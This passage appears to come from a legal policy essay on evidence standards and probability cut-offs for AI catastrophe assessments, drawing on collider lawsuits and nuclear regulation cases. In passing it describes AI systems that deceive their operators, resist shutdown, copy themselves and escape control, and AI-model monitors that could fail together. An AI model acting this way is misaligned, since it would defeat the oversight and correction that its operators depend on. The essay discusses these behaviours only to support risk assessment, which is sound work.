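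According to Johnson, each team found a substantial flaw in the other's argument. The Moon's survival is mainly evidence about iron nuclei, which are common in cosmic rays, but the collider used gold nuclei, which are more than three times as heavy. The argument from exploding stars works only if strangelets last long enough to reach a star. Adrian Kent, a theoretical physicist at Cambridge, pointed out that a strangelet that lasted between a millionth of a second and a million years could destroy the Earth and leave almost no trace in space. Kent also criticised how the teams had turned their results into statements about probability, and the Brookhaven panel revised its paper.

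The collider case shows how evidence can bear on a disaster with no precedent and where such evidence is likely to fail, though it does not show that the collider was dangerous. The safety argument depended on the resemblance between natural and artificial collisions. An AI company makes a similar inference when it treats an earlier model's safe record as evidence about a new one. A reviewer should ask which differences between the models could weaken that inference, as the difference between iron and gold could for the collider.

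Walter Wagner, whose letter to a magazine had helped start the controversy, sued in San Francisco in 1999 and in New York in 2000. In the San Francisco case, the government invoked sovereign immunity, the doctrine that nobody may sue the federal government without its consent, but the court never ruled on the defence. Johnson reports that neither case led to a meaningful review of whether the risk was acceptable.

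### The Large Hadron Collider

Wagner and Luis Sancho sued again in March 2008, this time over CERN's Large Hadron Collider. They alleged that it could destroy the Earth by producing a strangelet, a microscopic black hole or a magnetic monopole (a hypothetical particle with a single magnetic pole). The government relied on a review by CERN's safety group, which found "no basis for any concerns" about new particles or forms of matter.

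The U.S. District Court for the District of Hawaii dismissed *Sancho v. U.S. Department of Energy et al* (2008) without deciding who was right, because American involvement was too small to count as a "major Federal action" under NEPA. The United States had paid $531 million of a construction cost of at least $5.84 billion, had helped build 38 of about 1,890 superconducting magnets, and had no vote on CERN's council. The plaintiffs also relied on a European statement of the precautionary principle, the idea that governments may act against serious threats before the science is certain, but the judge held that it was not part of American law.

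Chief Judge Helen Gillmor recognised that scientists disagreed and that the debate mattered to more people than physicists, but she said that Congress's purpose in passing NEPA was not to bring that debate into federal court. That is a sensible limit on judges' work, but it does not mean that an assessor can leave a scientific disagreement out of an impact assessment, since CEQ had required agencies to report such disagreements.

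On appeal, the Ninth Circuit gave a different reason in *Luis Sancho, et al v. US Department of Energy, et al* (2010), a short opinion that does not bind later courts. It held that Wagner lacked standing, the right to bring a case, because he had not shown a "credible threat of harm". The judges added that an American impact statement would not have changed anything, since CERN controlled the machine and was not a party to the case.

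Standing was still an obstacle in June 2026, when the U.S. District Court for the Central District of California dismissed a suit about refineries that use hydrogen fluoride, a toxic chemical. In *Clean Air Council, et al. v. U.S. Environmental Protection Agency, et al* (2026), the court found that the plaintiffs had not alleged a "credible threat" that a merely probable harm would occur, but let them amend their complaint. Unlike the danger from strangelets, the harm hydrogen fluoride does to people is well understood.

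A drafter should therefore avoid borrowing the phrase "credible threat" from standing law, where it concerns how real the danger is to the person suing. That is a reasonable question at the start of a lawsuit, but an assessor has to ask whether a recognised method supports the scenario, and may not know how great the danger is until after the study.

If the Energy Department had been required to write an EIS for either collider, the strangelet would probably have deserved a short discussion under the 1986 rule. Experts could analyse each step using established physics, and the laboratories had already done so. An assessor can hardly call a scenario too speculative to discuss after commissioning a scientific study of it. That argument could, however, discourage companies from commissioning studies. One member of the Brookhaven panel, who thought the safety question absurd, observed that appointing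 a panel had made the question look legitimate. A rule could reduce the problem by stating that an internal study obliges the company to report the scenario but is not an admission that the danger is real.

### Precaution under European law

European judges have ruled more directly on how much evidence a government needs. In 1998 the EU's Council banned several antibiotics that farmers added to animal feed to speed growth, including virginiamycin, which Pfizer made. The Council feared that bacteria in animals would become resistant and pass that resistance to bacteria that infect people, so that some medicines might stop working. Pfizer challenged the ban in *Pfizer Animal Health v Council*.

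Before the full case, a judge refused to suspend the ban because such a transfer of resistance could not be "ruled out" and would have very serious consequences for public health, according to the Court of Justice of the European Union. On 11 September 2002, the court now called the General Court rejected all of Pfizer's claims, according to a summary by the United Nations Environment Programme (UNEP).

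*Precautionary principle*, a case note on the judgment, explains that the authorities did not need conclusive evidence that the risk was real or that the harm would be serious. They could act before anybody fell ill. But they could not rely on a "purely hypothetical approach to the risk" based on scientifically unverified conjecture.

The Pfizer rule is close to CEQ's, since both exclude mere conjecture and neither requires proof. But it governs when European authorities may ban a product, whereas CEQ's governed what American agencies had to study. A ban costs a company far more than a few pages of analysis, so evidence strong enough to justify a ban should be more than enough to put a scenario into an impact assessment. A European regulator could use that argument against an AI company that demands proof before it will analyse a risk.

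*Confronting Catastrophic Risk* (Druzin, Boute and Ramsden, 2025) argues that international law obliges states to reduce the risk of human extinction from AI. The paper accepts that there is no scientific consensus on the probability of extinction, but says experts generally agree that it is above zero. That would not be enough under Pfizer, because even a purely hypothetical risk may have a probability above zero. The argument would be stronger if it relied on tests and experiments that provide evidence that particular steps towards disaster could occur.

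### Five kinds of evidence about AI

Evidence about AI catastrophes varies greatly in quality, but people on both sides tend to discuss it all together. The table sorts the evidence by kind and applies CEQ's 1986 wording.

| Evidence | What it can show | What it leaves open | Credible under the 1986 wording? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Incidents and near misses | A failure has occurred in real use | Whether it could grow into a catastrophe | Yes, if somebody has investigated the cause |
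| Capability tests | A model can perform one step of the scenario | Whether anyone would take that step, and whether the others would work | Yes, if another team could repeat the test |
| Experiments that induce bad behaviour | A model can behave this way under stated conditions | How often those conditions arise in ordinary use | Yes for the mechanism, no for its frequency |
| Theoretical argument | The harm follows from stated assumptions | Whether the assumptions are true | Only if it uses an accepted theory or method |
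| Expert surveys | How many specialists take the risk seriously | Whether they are right, and for what reasons | Not alone |

Incidents are the easiest evidence to accept, but they need careful interpretation. The 1964 satellite accident showed that plutonium can spread across the globe when it burns up, but not how many people Cassini might kill. Similarly, an AI agent that deletes one customer's files shows that the safeguards can fail, but it would take separate evidence to show whether a thousand copies would fail together.

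Experiments that induce bad behaviour are the most disputed. Researchers may train a model to pursue a hidden goal, or put it in an artificial situation where deceiving its operators would help it finish a task. Critics object that the researchers created the behaviour themselves. The objection is strong when researchers train the behaviour into the model and then present it as a natural tendency. It is weaker when they use an ordinary model and change only its circumstances, because the tendency must have come from the model's normal training. Even a deliberately corrupted model can provide useful evidence on a narrower point, such as whether a company's safety checks would detect the corruption.

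Toxicologists have long faced a similar complaint about giving animals much larger doses than people would ever receive. Such a study may establish that a chemical can cause cancer but leave the risk at ordinary doses uncertain. The Oregon herbicide cases were partly about that uncertainty, and nobody resolved it by ignoring the studies. An AI assessor should state an experiment's conditions in the same sentence as its result, so that readers can judge how closely those conditions resemble normal use.

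Theoretical arguments vary most in credibility. The strangelet scenario came from equations that physicists had tested in other settings, and its assumptions were specific enough for critics to challenge one at a time. Many arguments about AI are verbal. One example is that a system with almost any goal will resist shutdown because it cannot achieve the goal once it is off. This is reasonable, but it assumes that the system pursues a goal consistently and understands what shutdown means. The argument is a good reason to run an experiment, but it would count as credible evidence only if somebody expressed it in an accepted framework, such as decision theory, and showed that its assumptions fit the system under assessment.

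Surveys are often the first evidence people cite. Druzin and colleagues mention a 2022 survey in which over a third of researchers said that AI could cause a catastrophe this century at least as bad as an all-out nuclear war. The question asked what *could* happen, so the answers do not measure likelihood, and they do not describe a mechanism that an assessor could analyse. The survey is also old, since the models of 2022 were far less capable than those of 2026. But the result makes it hard for a company to dismiss the concern as eccentric, and it is a good reason to find out why the researchers hold this view.

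A realistic scenario will usually combine several kinds of evidence. Suppose that copies of the AI agent that nobody has tested for longer than three days evade shutdown across several customers. An induced-behaviour experiment might show that a similar model sometimes resists shutdown. A capability test might show that the agent can copy itself to another computer, and an incident report might show that staff took hours to notice an earlier fault. If the assessor has only a verbal argument that the copies would cooperate, that is the least supported part of the scenario. Grading the scenario as a whole would hide this weakness, and could make the company's case or its critics' case look stronger than it is.

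### The dispute over evidence-based AI policy

Policymakers have also disagreed about how much evidence AI laws require. On 29 September 2024, California's governor, Gavin Newsom, vetoed SB 1047, an earlier and stricter bill than SB 53. He objected that the bill was not informed by an empirical analysis of how AI systems and their capabilities were developing. At the time, many researchers and companies were calling for "evidence-based" AI policy.

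The *International AI Safety Report*, which Yoshua Bengio and a large group of experts published in January 2025, described an "evidence dilemma". If governments act early on limited evidence, their measures may be ineffective or unnecessary, but if they wait for strong evidence, a sudden advance in capability may leave society unprepared.

Stephen Casper, David Krueger and Dylan Hadfield-Menell responded more sharply in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025). They agreed that policy needs evidence, but argued that too high a standard leads governments to neglect some risks systematically, because familiar and measurable harms are easier to study and companies choose what to disclose about their own systems. They also compared current demands for evidence with those the tobacco industry made in the 1960s and the fossil fuel industry made in the 1980s to delay regulation. They concluded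 that the first aim of regulation should be to produce evidence, and listed 15 ways to do it.

Their point about selective evidence is convincing, especially for impact assessments, where the company that benefits from a gap in the evidence may also control the research that could fill it. The tobacco comparison is less exact because, by the mid-1960s, scientists already had strong evidence that smoking caused lung cancer, and the industry refused to accept it. That history is a warning against companies that keep demanding more proof as evidence accumulates, but it gives less support to acting on a risk for which the evidence is still thin.

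The two sides are closer than their slogans suggest. The expert group that Newsom convened after the veto said in June 2025 that evidence-based policy should use modelling, simulations, adversarial tests and historical comparisons as well as observed harm. In its report, the group noted that people can predict the terrible damage a nuclear weapon would do without watching one explode. Few people asking for more evidence would object to such predictions in principle, though they may disagree about which AI predictions are equally reliable.

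The dilemma is also less severe for an impact assessment than for a ban or a licensing system. If a company studies a disaster that turns out to be impossible, it loses some staff time and adds a few pages to its assessment. The study may even supply the missing evidence. Some standard is still necessary because the work adds up when critics propose dozens of scenarios, but it should be lower than the standard a government would need to meet to stop a product.

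### General acceptance in a young field

CEQ's phrase "generally accepted in the scientific community" could still cause problems in AI impact assessments. Researchers invent new tests every year and disagree about what those tests measure. A company might argue that no method for detecting deception in a model is generally accepted, so its assessment can leave deception out.

American courts had a similar difficulty with expert witnesses. In *Frye v. United States* (1923), a court excluded an early lie-detector test because the method had not gained general acceptance in its field. In *Daubert v. Merrell Dow Pharmaceuticals* (1993), the U.S. Supreme Court replaced the general-acceptance test in federal courts. Federal judges now consider whether the theory is testable, whether other scientists have reviewed it, and how often the method is wrong. General acceptance is still relevant, but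 judges can admit evidence based on a new method without it.

CEQ's wording allows a similar reply. The phrase applies to methods, and a young field can use established ones. A researcher who compares two groups of models that differ in one condition, and publishes enough detail for others to repeat the work, is using a method that scientists accepted long before AI existed, though the particular test may be new. CEQ also wanted to avoid prescribing methods that might soon be out of date, which suggests that it did not mean to limit science to the techniques of 1986.

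This reply works better for experiments than for forecasts. Nobody has an established way to predict how a more capable model will behave from tests on a weaker one, and standard statistics won't help much if the new model differs in an important way. An assessor should disclose this, like any other important gap in its knowledge.

It is also difficult to decide who belongs to the "scientific community". Johnson cites the judge and legal scholar Richard Posner, who noted that every member of the Brookhaven panel either planned to take part in the collider's experiments or wanted its results for theoretical work. Their expertise came partly from their interest in the subject, which does not by itself make their conclusions wrong. But some of the critics who found problems in the two studies were outside the teams, and much of their criticism came after newspapers had reported that the collider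 was safe. In AI, many of the people who best understand the latest models work for the companies that sell them. If general acceptance means acceptance by those people, the industry can keep an inconvenient method out of assessments by declining to adopt it.

A drafter could therefore replace general acceptance with a more concrete test. Evidence would count as credible if it came from an investigated incident, an experiment that an independent team with access to the model could repeat, or a theoretical argument with stated assumptions that others could check. The assessor would apply this test to each link in a scenario, report any opposing result that also met it, and disclose who paid for the work. For any link without such support, the assessor would suggest an experiment or observation that could provide it.

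## Setting a probability below which a scenario may be left out

Good evidence can support a scenario that is still extremely unlikely. A probability cut-off, a stated likelihood below which an assessor may leave a scenario out, seems to be a simple way to decide such cases. None of the AI laws described above sets one. American nuclear regulators have used cut-offs for decades, and drafters of AI laws can learn from the difficulties those regulators have had.

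### From "remote" to a number

In the early 1970s the Atomic Energy Commission ranked reactor accidents from Class 1, trivial and fairly common, to Class 9, catastrophic and very unlikely. In a Class 9 accident every safety system would fail at once, and both the steel around the core and three feet of concrete would break open. In its environmental impact statement for two reactors near Charlotte, North Carolina, the Commission acknowledged that the consequences could be severe but called the risk extremely low because the probability was so small.

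The estimates behind that statement came from a 1957 study. Some of the experts refused to give a number because they thought it would be meaningless. Others put the yearly chance of a major accident at a large reactor between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in a billion. The same study estimated that an accident at a reactor one-seventh the size of those planned near Charlotte could kill up to 3,400 people. Together, these figures imply an average of anywhere from one death every 30 years to one every 300,000 years, depending on which expert's estimate is used.

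A local group challenged the construction licence and lost in *Carolina Environmental Study Group v. United States* (D.C. Cir. 1975). The group tended to equate risk with the size of the damage, and it accused the Commission of equating risk with probability. The court rejected both approaches because an agency has to consider both probability and consequences. It added that an event could be so improbable as to be "almost totally unworthy of consideration", but did not say how improbable. The court did not have to test the Commission's low probability estimate or the method behind it, because the group had disputed neither.

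The D.C. Circuit (1979) later treated it as well settled that the regulator could ignore the environmental effects of Class 9 accidents, although it acknowledged that a 1975 government study had found them significantly more probable than the 1957 study had. An AI rule should avoid this problem by requiring assessors to compare a scenario's probability with the threshold again whenever the estimate changes.

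The regulator changed its practice before the courts required it to. According to *Item A-33*, from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), a typical accident review in the 1970s consisted of two pages of prose about probabilities and a one-page table of consequences. The table covered every class of accident except Class 9, the most severe. The Environmental Protection Agency and the Interior Department asked for the missing figures. In June 1980 the NRC, which had taken over the regulation of civilian reactors, adopted an interim policy of considering accidents according to their risk.

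### The Energy Department's bands

The Energy Department, which runs nuclear weapons laboratories, gave its staff actual numbers. They appear in the U.S. Department of Energy's *Recommendations for Analyzing Accidents under the National Environmental Policy Act* (2002), which interpreted CEQ's 1986 rule. CEQ has since repealed that rule, so the numbers are more useful as a model than as a guide to current duties. The department advised as follows:

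- Accidents with a frequency below 1 in a million a year are generally unimportant to a decision about a facility that will last a few decades.
- Staff should still consider those between 1 in a million and 1 in 10 million a year if the consequences may be very large.
- Those below 1 in 10 million a year rarely need examination.

The second band is the most useful to copy because it lets severity affect whether a scenario gets studied. However, the department did not define "very large", and below 1 in 10 million, severity has almost no effect on that decision.

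The bands use yearly figures, but the department treated the probability over a project's life as the real measure. An accident with a yearly chance of 1 in a million has about a 3 in 100,000 chance of happening over 30 years. Staff had to report both the yearly and the lifetime probability. They also had to report probability and consequences separately, because multiplying them hides how large each is.

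The department's review of Los Alamos National Laboratory shows why it matters to describe a range of accidents. A moderate earthquake there might cause about 16 fatal cancers and was expected about once in 350 years, for an average of 0.046 deaths a year. A wildfire would cause only 0.34 fatal cancers but was expected about once in ten years, for an average of 0.034 deaths a year. A huge earthquake that damaged every building might cause 230 fatal cancers, but it was so rare that it averaged less than 0.01 deaths a year. An EIS that described only the worst accident would have left out the wildfire, which had a higher average death toll.

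The draft considered fires in single buildings but left out a fire across the whole site until a forester from the neighbouring national forest raised the danger at a public hearing. The laboratory then cleared trees and replaced wooden pallets with aluminium ones. In May 2000 a wildfire burned about 30 percent of the site, and the only serious property damage there was to temporary structures such as trailers. The department later advised staff to consider analysing any physically possible accident in which the public showed a keen interest, even if it was not reasonably foreseeable. Staff who left such an accident out had to explain why.

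### Fuel pools at Shearon Harris

In 1998 the company that ran the Shearon Harris nuclear plant in North Carolina asked to store used fuel in two more pools of water. Orange County demanded an environmental impact statement (EIS). The county described a chain of seven events: damage to the reactor core, failure of the containment building, loss of cooling in the pools, radiation that kept staff away, failure to restart the cooling, evaporation of the water, and a fire in the stored fuel.

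By then the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) had told its licensing boards, which hear such disputes, to base any finding of remoteness on actual probabilities. If a board put the probability of a whole accident sequence at 1 in 10,000 per reactor-year (one reactor running for one year), the NRC wanted to consider the matter itself. It left lower figures to the boards' judgment. The board in this case asked each side for its best estimate. The table gives the running totals from the NRC's *Carolina Power & Light Co. (Shearon Harris Nuclear Power Plant)* (2001). A dash means that the party combined that stage with a later one.

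| Chance per reactor-year that events reach this stage | Orange County | The company | NRC staff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Core damage | 3.1 in 100,000 | – | 1.2 in 10,000 |
| Containment fails | 1.6 in 100,000 | 7.7 in a million | – |
| Pools lose cooling | 1.6 in 100,000 | – | 6.3 in a million |
| Staff cannot restore cooling | 1.6 in 100,000 | – | 2 in 10 million |
| Stored fuel burns | 1.6 in 100,000 | 2.7 in 100 million | 2 in 10 million |

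The county's final figure is almost 600 times the company's, although the two began from similar positions. The NRC staff thought core damage more likely than the county did. The difference came from assumptions about what people would do after the reactor accident. The county assumed that radiation would certainly keep everyone away from the pools. It argued that workers should not, and would not, accept more than 5 rem of radiation, the normal yearly limit. The NRC staff used the emergency limit of 25 rem and put the chance that workers would fail to restore cooling at 10 percent. They thought this was cautious but admitted that nobody had developed a method for estimating human error in such a situation.

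The board preferred the NRC staff's analysis, with good reason on this record. The county's only expert had assumed that radioactive material would settle evenly in a circle around the plant, regardless of the wind or the position of the buildings. Still, the scenario fell below the threshold partly because of a judgment about human behaviour. An AI assessor who relies on employees to notice a misbehaving model and shut it down would have to make a similar judgment.

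The company and the NRC staff asked the board to declare that any scenario with a probability around 1 in a million was remote and speculative. The board declined to set a general threshold and held only that 2 in 10 million was low enough, so the company did not have to wait for an EIS. The NRC called the board's approach reasonable in its *Memorandum and Order* and refused to review it. The D.C. Circuit denied the county's petition in 2002, according to a later NRC decision.

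Stating the probability per reactor-year makes it look smaller than other units might. At 2 in 10 million a year, one plant would have a 1 in 125,000 chance of such a fire over 40 years. If 100 plants had the same risk, the chance of at least one fire would be about 1 in 1,250. An AI rule would have to specify a period and whether its cut-off applies to one copy of a model, all copies together, or every model the company sells. Otherwise, a company could choose a unit that puts almost any scenario below the cut-off.

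### Storage casks under a flight path

A company called Private Fuel Storage wanted to keep used reactor fuel in 4,000 steel and concrete casks on the Skull Valley Goshute reservation in Utah. F-16 fighters from a nearby air force base flew over the site. Nobody had set a cut-off probability for aircraft crashes at this kind of facility, so the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (2001) had to choose one.

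The NRC set the threshold at 1 in a million a year. The figure for reactors was generally 1 in 10 million, and Utah wanted the same for the storage site. The NRC accepted a higher probability because it expected a crash there to do much less harm than one at a reactor. It reasoned that the casks would have no great heat or pressure to spread radioactive material, and that the fuel would already have lost some of its radioactivity.

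The NRC had used the same figure in 1996 for the surface buildings of a permanent waste repository. It assumed that an accident there would expose a person to about 20 rem, which carries roughly a 1 percent chance of fatal cancer. If such an accident had a yearly chance of 1 in a million, that person's added risk of death would be 1 in 100 million a year, which the NRC considered negligible.

This calculation is a better model for AI than the cut-off, because it estimates the harm from the scenarios left out. But the NRC calculated the risk to an individual, which is the same whether a hundred people or a million live nearby. Someone writing a rule about mass casualties should calculate total deaths instead.

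The approach also depends on estimating the consequences correctly. Utah's expert thought a crash could expose people to much larger radiation doses. Most of the commissioners gave this little weight because the expert had not explained the assumptions behind it. Commissioner Greta Dicus would have sent the case back to establish whether the harm would be closer to that of a repository accident or a reactor accident. Her course was sounder because the choice of cut-off depended on the answer. In 2005 a licensing board found, with one judge dissenting, that the probability of the F-16 accident was below 1 in a million a year, according to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Memorandum and Order (Ruling on Reconsideration Motion)*.

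Drafters should not copy the Utah figure straight into an assessment rule. Regulators used it to decide which crashes the casks had to withstand, and strengthening 4,000 casks costs far more than writing a few pages about a crash. The cut-off for leaving a scenario out of an assessment should therefore be lower than the cut-off for ignoring it in a design.

### Probability and consequences together

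Two later court decisions limited how far the NRC could rely on low probability alone. In *Limerick Ecology Action v. NRC* (1989), the NRC had refused to study design changes that might reduce the harm from a severe accident at a reactor in a heavily populated part of Pennsylvania. It relied on a general policy statement about reactor safety. The Third Circuit, a federal appeals court, held that the policy statement did not justify the refusal. The NRC had not found severe accidents at Limerick to be remote and speculative, and their consequences would depend on how many people lived around the plant.

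In *New York v. NRC* (2012), the D.C. Circuit held that an agency must normally examine both the probability of a harm and its consequences, and may skip the consequences only if the probability is effectively zero. The case concerned a rule on used fuel, in effect from January 2011, in which the Nuclear Regulatory Commission expressed reasonable assurance that a permanent repository would be available "when necessary". The court struck down the rule, partly because the Commission had not considered what would happen if nobody ever built a repository. The Commission had also dismissed fires in storage pools as very unlikely without examining the damage they would do.

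That test is stricter than a cutoff of 1 in a million. It sensibly requires assessors to estimate the damage before dismissing a scenario as too unlikely, because how small the probability must be depends on the damage. Courts would still defer heavily to an agency that had considered both and found the combined risk minor.

Judges have disagreed about whether an agency may report only the combined figure. In a dispute over trucks carrying radioactive material, a trial judge faulted the Transportation Department for considering only the overall risk of an accident. The judge wanted the department to distinguish frequent, minor accidents from rare, severe ones (Environmental Law Reporter, 1983). An appeals court reversed the decision, reasoning that overall risk already accounts for severity. That is mathematically correct, but people may reasonably prefer a thousand small accidents to one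 that destroys a city, and they cannot express that preference if they see only the total.

### What a flat cut-off leaves out

The figures in the rest of this discussion are illustrative unless a source is named. Suppose one scenario has a yearly chance of 1 in 1,000 and would kill 100 people. Its expected harm, the probability multiplied by the number of deaths, is 0.1 deaths a year. Another has a yearly chance of 1 in 10 million and would kill 100 million people, so its expected harm is 10 deaths a year. An assessor using a cut-off of 1 in a million would include the first scenario and could leave out the second, although the second has a hundred times the expected harm.

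A drafter could fix this by lowering the cut-off as the number of deaths rises. The table shows the result if the rule covers every scenario with at least 0.1 expected deaths a year.

| Deaths if the scenario happens | Include it if the yearly chance is at least |
|---|---|
| 100 | 1 in 1,000 |
| 10,000 | 1 in 100,000 |
| 1 million | 1 in 10 million |
| 100 million | 1 in a billion |

The last row is the difficult one, because nobody can distinguish a 1 in a billion chance of an AI disaster from a 1 in 10 million chance. A sliding cut-off would therefore exclude almost none of the largest disasters. A critic could also get any scenario into the assessment by raising the imagined death toll, because a human extinction scenario would pass with a yearly chance of only about 1 in 80 billion.

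This is a better reason to apply the evidence test first than to reject expected harm altogether, as some people would. If no investigated incident, repeatable experiment or checkable theory supports a link in the scenario, the assessor can say so without calculating anything. The assessor can then use expected harm to compare the scenarios that remain.

### Splitting one scenario into ten

The effect of any cut-off also depends on what counts as one scenario. Suppose an AI agent has a 5 in a million chance each year of escaping its operator's control and causing mass casualties. An assessor divides this scenario into ten equally likely variants, according to which kind of customer's system the agent escapes through, so each has a yearly chance of 5 in 10 million. With a cut-off of 1 in a million, all ten variants would be left out of the assessment, although the total chance of the disaster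 is still 5 in a million.

An assessor can do this honestly, because adding detail makes any scenario less probable. The Energy Department told its staff never to make one version of this mistake. Because bad weather can make a release of radioactive material more harmful, an assessor might consider an accident only in extremely unfavourable weather, multiply the accident's probability by the small chance of that weather, and then drop the whole accident as too unlikely.

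Ordinary categories can have a similar effect. Three Mile Island's second reactor stood 2.7 miles from an airport. Calculations put the chance of a 200,000-pound aircraft hitting it above 1 in 10 million, so the reactor had to withstand that crash. Heavier aircraft also used the airport, but a crash by one of them was unlikely enough to be left out of the design. There may be good engineering reasons to sort aircraft by weight, but the narrower the weight classes, the fewer crashes will reach the cut-off.

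The remedy is to add up the probabilities of all the variants that lead to the same kind of harm before comparing the total with the threshold. The NRC staff did this in Utah, where they added civilian and military crashes together and got 7.4 in 10 million. An AI rule should require assessors to do the same and to list the variants so that a reviewer can check the sum.

Opponents can also abuse addition by combining the probabilities of unrelated dangers until the total passes the threshold. A fair test is whether the same safeguard would stop all the scenarios. By this test, an assessor would add the probabilities of ten routes by which an agent might evade the same shutdown system, but would not include the probability that an agent gives a farmer bad advice about pesticides.

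### Allowing for a mistaken estimate

At Shearon Harris, Orange County raised the more basic objection that no calculation could account for unforeseen accident sequences, gross design errors or malice. The board replied that the county had offered only general concerns about the method, and that experts had reviewed the NRC staff's work. This does not fully answer the objection, because nobody can specify a sequence that nobody has foreseen. But if general doubts were enough to reject an estimate, the board could not have relied on any estimate.

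Toby Ord, Rafaela Hillerbrand and Anders Sandberg offered a way to put a size on this doubt in *Probing the Improbable* (2010). They pointed out that a risk estimate holds only if the argument behind it is sound. The full probability of a disaster is therefore:

P(disaster) = P(disaster if the argument is sound) × P(sound) + P(disaster if it is flawed) × P(flawed)

Suppose a company calculates that its model has a 1 in a billion chance of causing a catastrophe. There is a 1 percent chance that the calculation contains a serious mistake, and if it does, the real risk is 1 in 1,000. The overall risk is the sum of the risks from these two cases. The case where the calculation is right contributes slightly less than 1 in a billion, and the case where it is wrong contributes 0.01 × 0.001, or 1 in 100,000. The total is therefore about 1 in 100,000, which is ten thousand times the company's figure.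 Making the original calculation more precise would hardly change this total, because almost all of it comes from the possibility of a serious mistake.

The same calculation could have changed the result at Shearon Harris. If there was a 1 percent chance that the NRC staff had overlooked something important, and the true probability in that case was 1 in 10,000, the total would have risen from 0.2 in a million to about 1.2 in a million, above the threshold the staff had proposed.

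The weak point is the estimate of the risk if the argument is flawed. This estimate has a large effect on the total and usually has the least evidence behind it, so a critic who simply asserts a high figure for it has proved very little. A mistake in the argument might make no difference, or it might have made the danger look bigger than it is. In the company's example, if the risk were still 1 in a billion after correcting the mistake, the total would not change.

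The formula is more useful for showing how confident a company must be to meet a cut-off. If the risk would be 1 in 1,000 when the company's analysis is seriously mistaken, the overall risk can be below 1 in a million only if the chance of such a mistake is less than 1 in 1,000. Few people can be that sure of any argument about a new technology. A second team can reduce the chance of a mistake by reaching the same answer with a different method, but it helps much less if it reuses the first team's assumptions.

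### Estimates of AI risk

Researchers have begun to adapt probabilistic risk assessment, a method used in nuclear engineering, to AI. Engineers use it to estimate the chance of a reactor accident by breaking the accident into failures of pumps, valves, power supplies and operators, estimating the probability of each, and combining the results. It works best when engineers can list the ways a system may fail and have records of how often its parts fail.

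Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues (2025), in *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI*, explain that AI fits this method badly because nobody can divide a large neural network into parts with known failure rates, and the system may fail in ways its designers never considered. They compare the task to assessing a control system that could rewrite its own logic while running. Their method starts from a structured list of the AI system's capabilities, knowledge and access. Assessors trace paths from these features to harm in society, and from each harm back to the features that would make it possible. They then place likelihood and severity in broad bands, such as powers of ten, and record the evidence and assumptions behind each choice.

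The bands reflect how thin the evidence is, but they do not work well with a sharp legal cut-off. A band from 1 in 10 million to 1 in 100,000, for example, lies on both sides of a 1 in a million cut-off. Uncertainty also grows along a chain of events. If an assessor can estimate the probability of each of seven steps only within a factor of ten, the product could in principle vary by a factor of 10 million. Some errors will probably cancel out, unless one optimistic assessor made all seven estimates.

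Multiplying failure rates can also understate the risk when safeguards share a weakness. Suppose three safeguards each fail 1 percent of the time. If they fail independently, all three will fail together 1 time in a million, which might be low enough to leave the scenario out. But if all three rely on copies of the same AI model to detect problems, the others may miss whatever one misses, and the chance that all three fail could be close to 1 percent. An assessor should therefore estimate the chance that each safeguard fails given that the earlier ones already have.

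*Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) draws on a workshop with 22 experts and compares two ways to produce such estimates. In the first, assessors write detailed scenarios and estimate the likelihood and harm of each. The second uses a Bayesian network, a diagram of linked events in which the probability of each event depends on those that lead to it. A network can represent safeguards that fail together, and assessors can update it with new test results or incidents. But somebody still has to supply the starting probabilities, and experts find it hard to calibrate theirs so that, for example, events they call 10 percent likely happen about 10 percent of the time.

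Jackson and colleagues found no consensus on what counts as the state of the art in modelling AI risk. The EU's Code of Practice requires state-of-the-art methods but doesn't define them, so two companies could use different methods, get figures as far apart as those at Shearon Harris, and both claim to comply. The Shearon Harris parties at least started from the same studies of the plant, and other experts had already checked those studies.

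Assessors can use these estimates to rank scenarios, find the weakest safeguard and see where a new experiment would help most, but the estimates are not yet good enough to justify leaving out a catastrophic scenario. Cut-offs are easier to defend for the familiar parts of an AI system, such as a data centre's cooling or backup power, because engineers have failure records for them.

A drafter who still wants a cut-off could use it to decide how fully a scenario must be analysed, but not whether to include it. An estimate above the cut-off would require a full analysis. An estimate below it would allow a shorter one, which would still have to name the scenario and describe its consequences. The shorter analysis would be allowed only if the top of the assessor's probability range was also below the cut-off after the assessor had added up the scenario's variants, covered the whole period of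 use and allowed for a mistake in the argument. If the assessor could not defend even a broad range, the cut-off would not apply, and the choice of scenarios would need a rule that does not depend on probabilities.

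## Choosing scenarios when no probability can be given

Under deep uncertainty, an assessor has no usable probability and may not even be able to list all the possible disasters. Decision theorists have worked for decades on disasters they can describe, but they offer much less guidance on disasters nobody has thought of.

### Farber's template for regulators

Farber (2022), in *Catastrophic uncertainty and regulatory impact analysis*, suggested using CEQ's 1986 wording outside environmental law, in the cost-benefit studies that federal agencies write when they propose regulations. Farber was concerned about catastrophes that are very rare or have no precedent, and gave runaway AI as an example. An agency proposing a rule for frontier AI would need a way to account for the disasters the rule might prevent.

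The White House Office of Management and Budget (OMB) explains how to do these studies in Circular A-4. The 2003 version has only a short passage on risks that nobody can quantify. If the science is too uncertain to show how likely each scenario is, the agency may present "a range of plausible scenarios" with any information that helps to identify the most likely ones. Farber complained that the passage did not explain how to construct the scenarios or how to use them. OMB replaced the circular in November 2023, but in January 2025 President Trump ordered it to revoke the new version and reinstate the 2003 one.

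Farber chose CEQ's wording partly because agencies and courts already knew it, and partly because an agency often has to write an environmental study of the same decision. Both advantages have shrunk since CEQ removed its rules. The structure is still useful because an agency that follows it has to explain why a gap in its knowledge matters and then evaluate the harm anyway. CEQ also asked for generally accepted methods, but Farber concedes that decision scientists have not agreed on how to analyse uncertain catastrophes. He therefore wanted his template to mention some leading techniques, and expected agencies to explain which they had used and why.

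### Is the probability really missing?

Phillips-Robins (2022), in *Catastrophic Risk, Uncertainty, and Agency Analysis*, rejects the idea of deep uncertainty as incoherent in practical policymaking. Drawing partly on the economist Milton Friedman, Phillips-Robins argues that people reveal probabilities through their choices. Someone who takes the New York subway to work must think an attack that day very unlikely, even if they refuse to give a number. A regulator who does nothing about a risk likewise reveals a judgment about how probable it is.

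Critics reply that a number obtained in this way may be worthless. The philosopher Jon Elster pointed out that a political scientist could be made to estimate the probability that Norway will be a democracy in 3000, but nobody would act on the estimate. Phillips-Robins answers that people should respond to poor estimates by making better ones.

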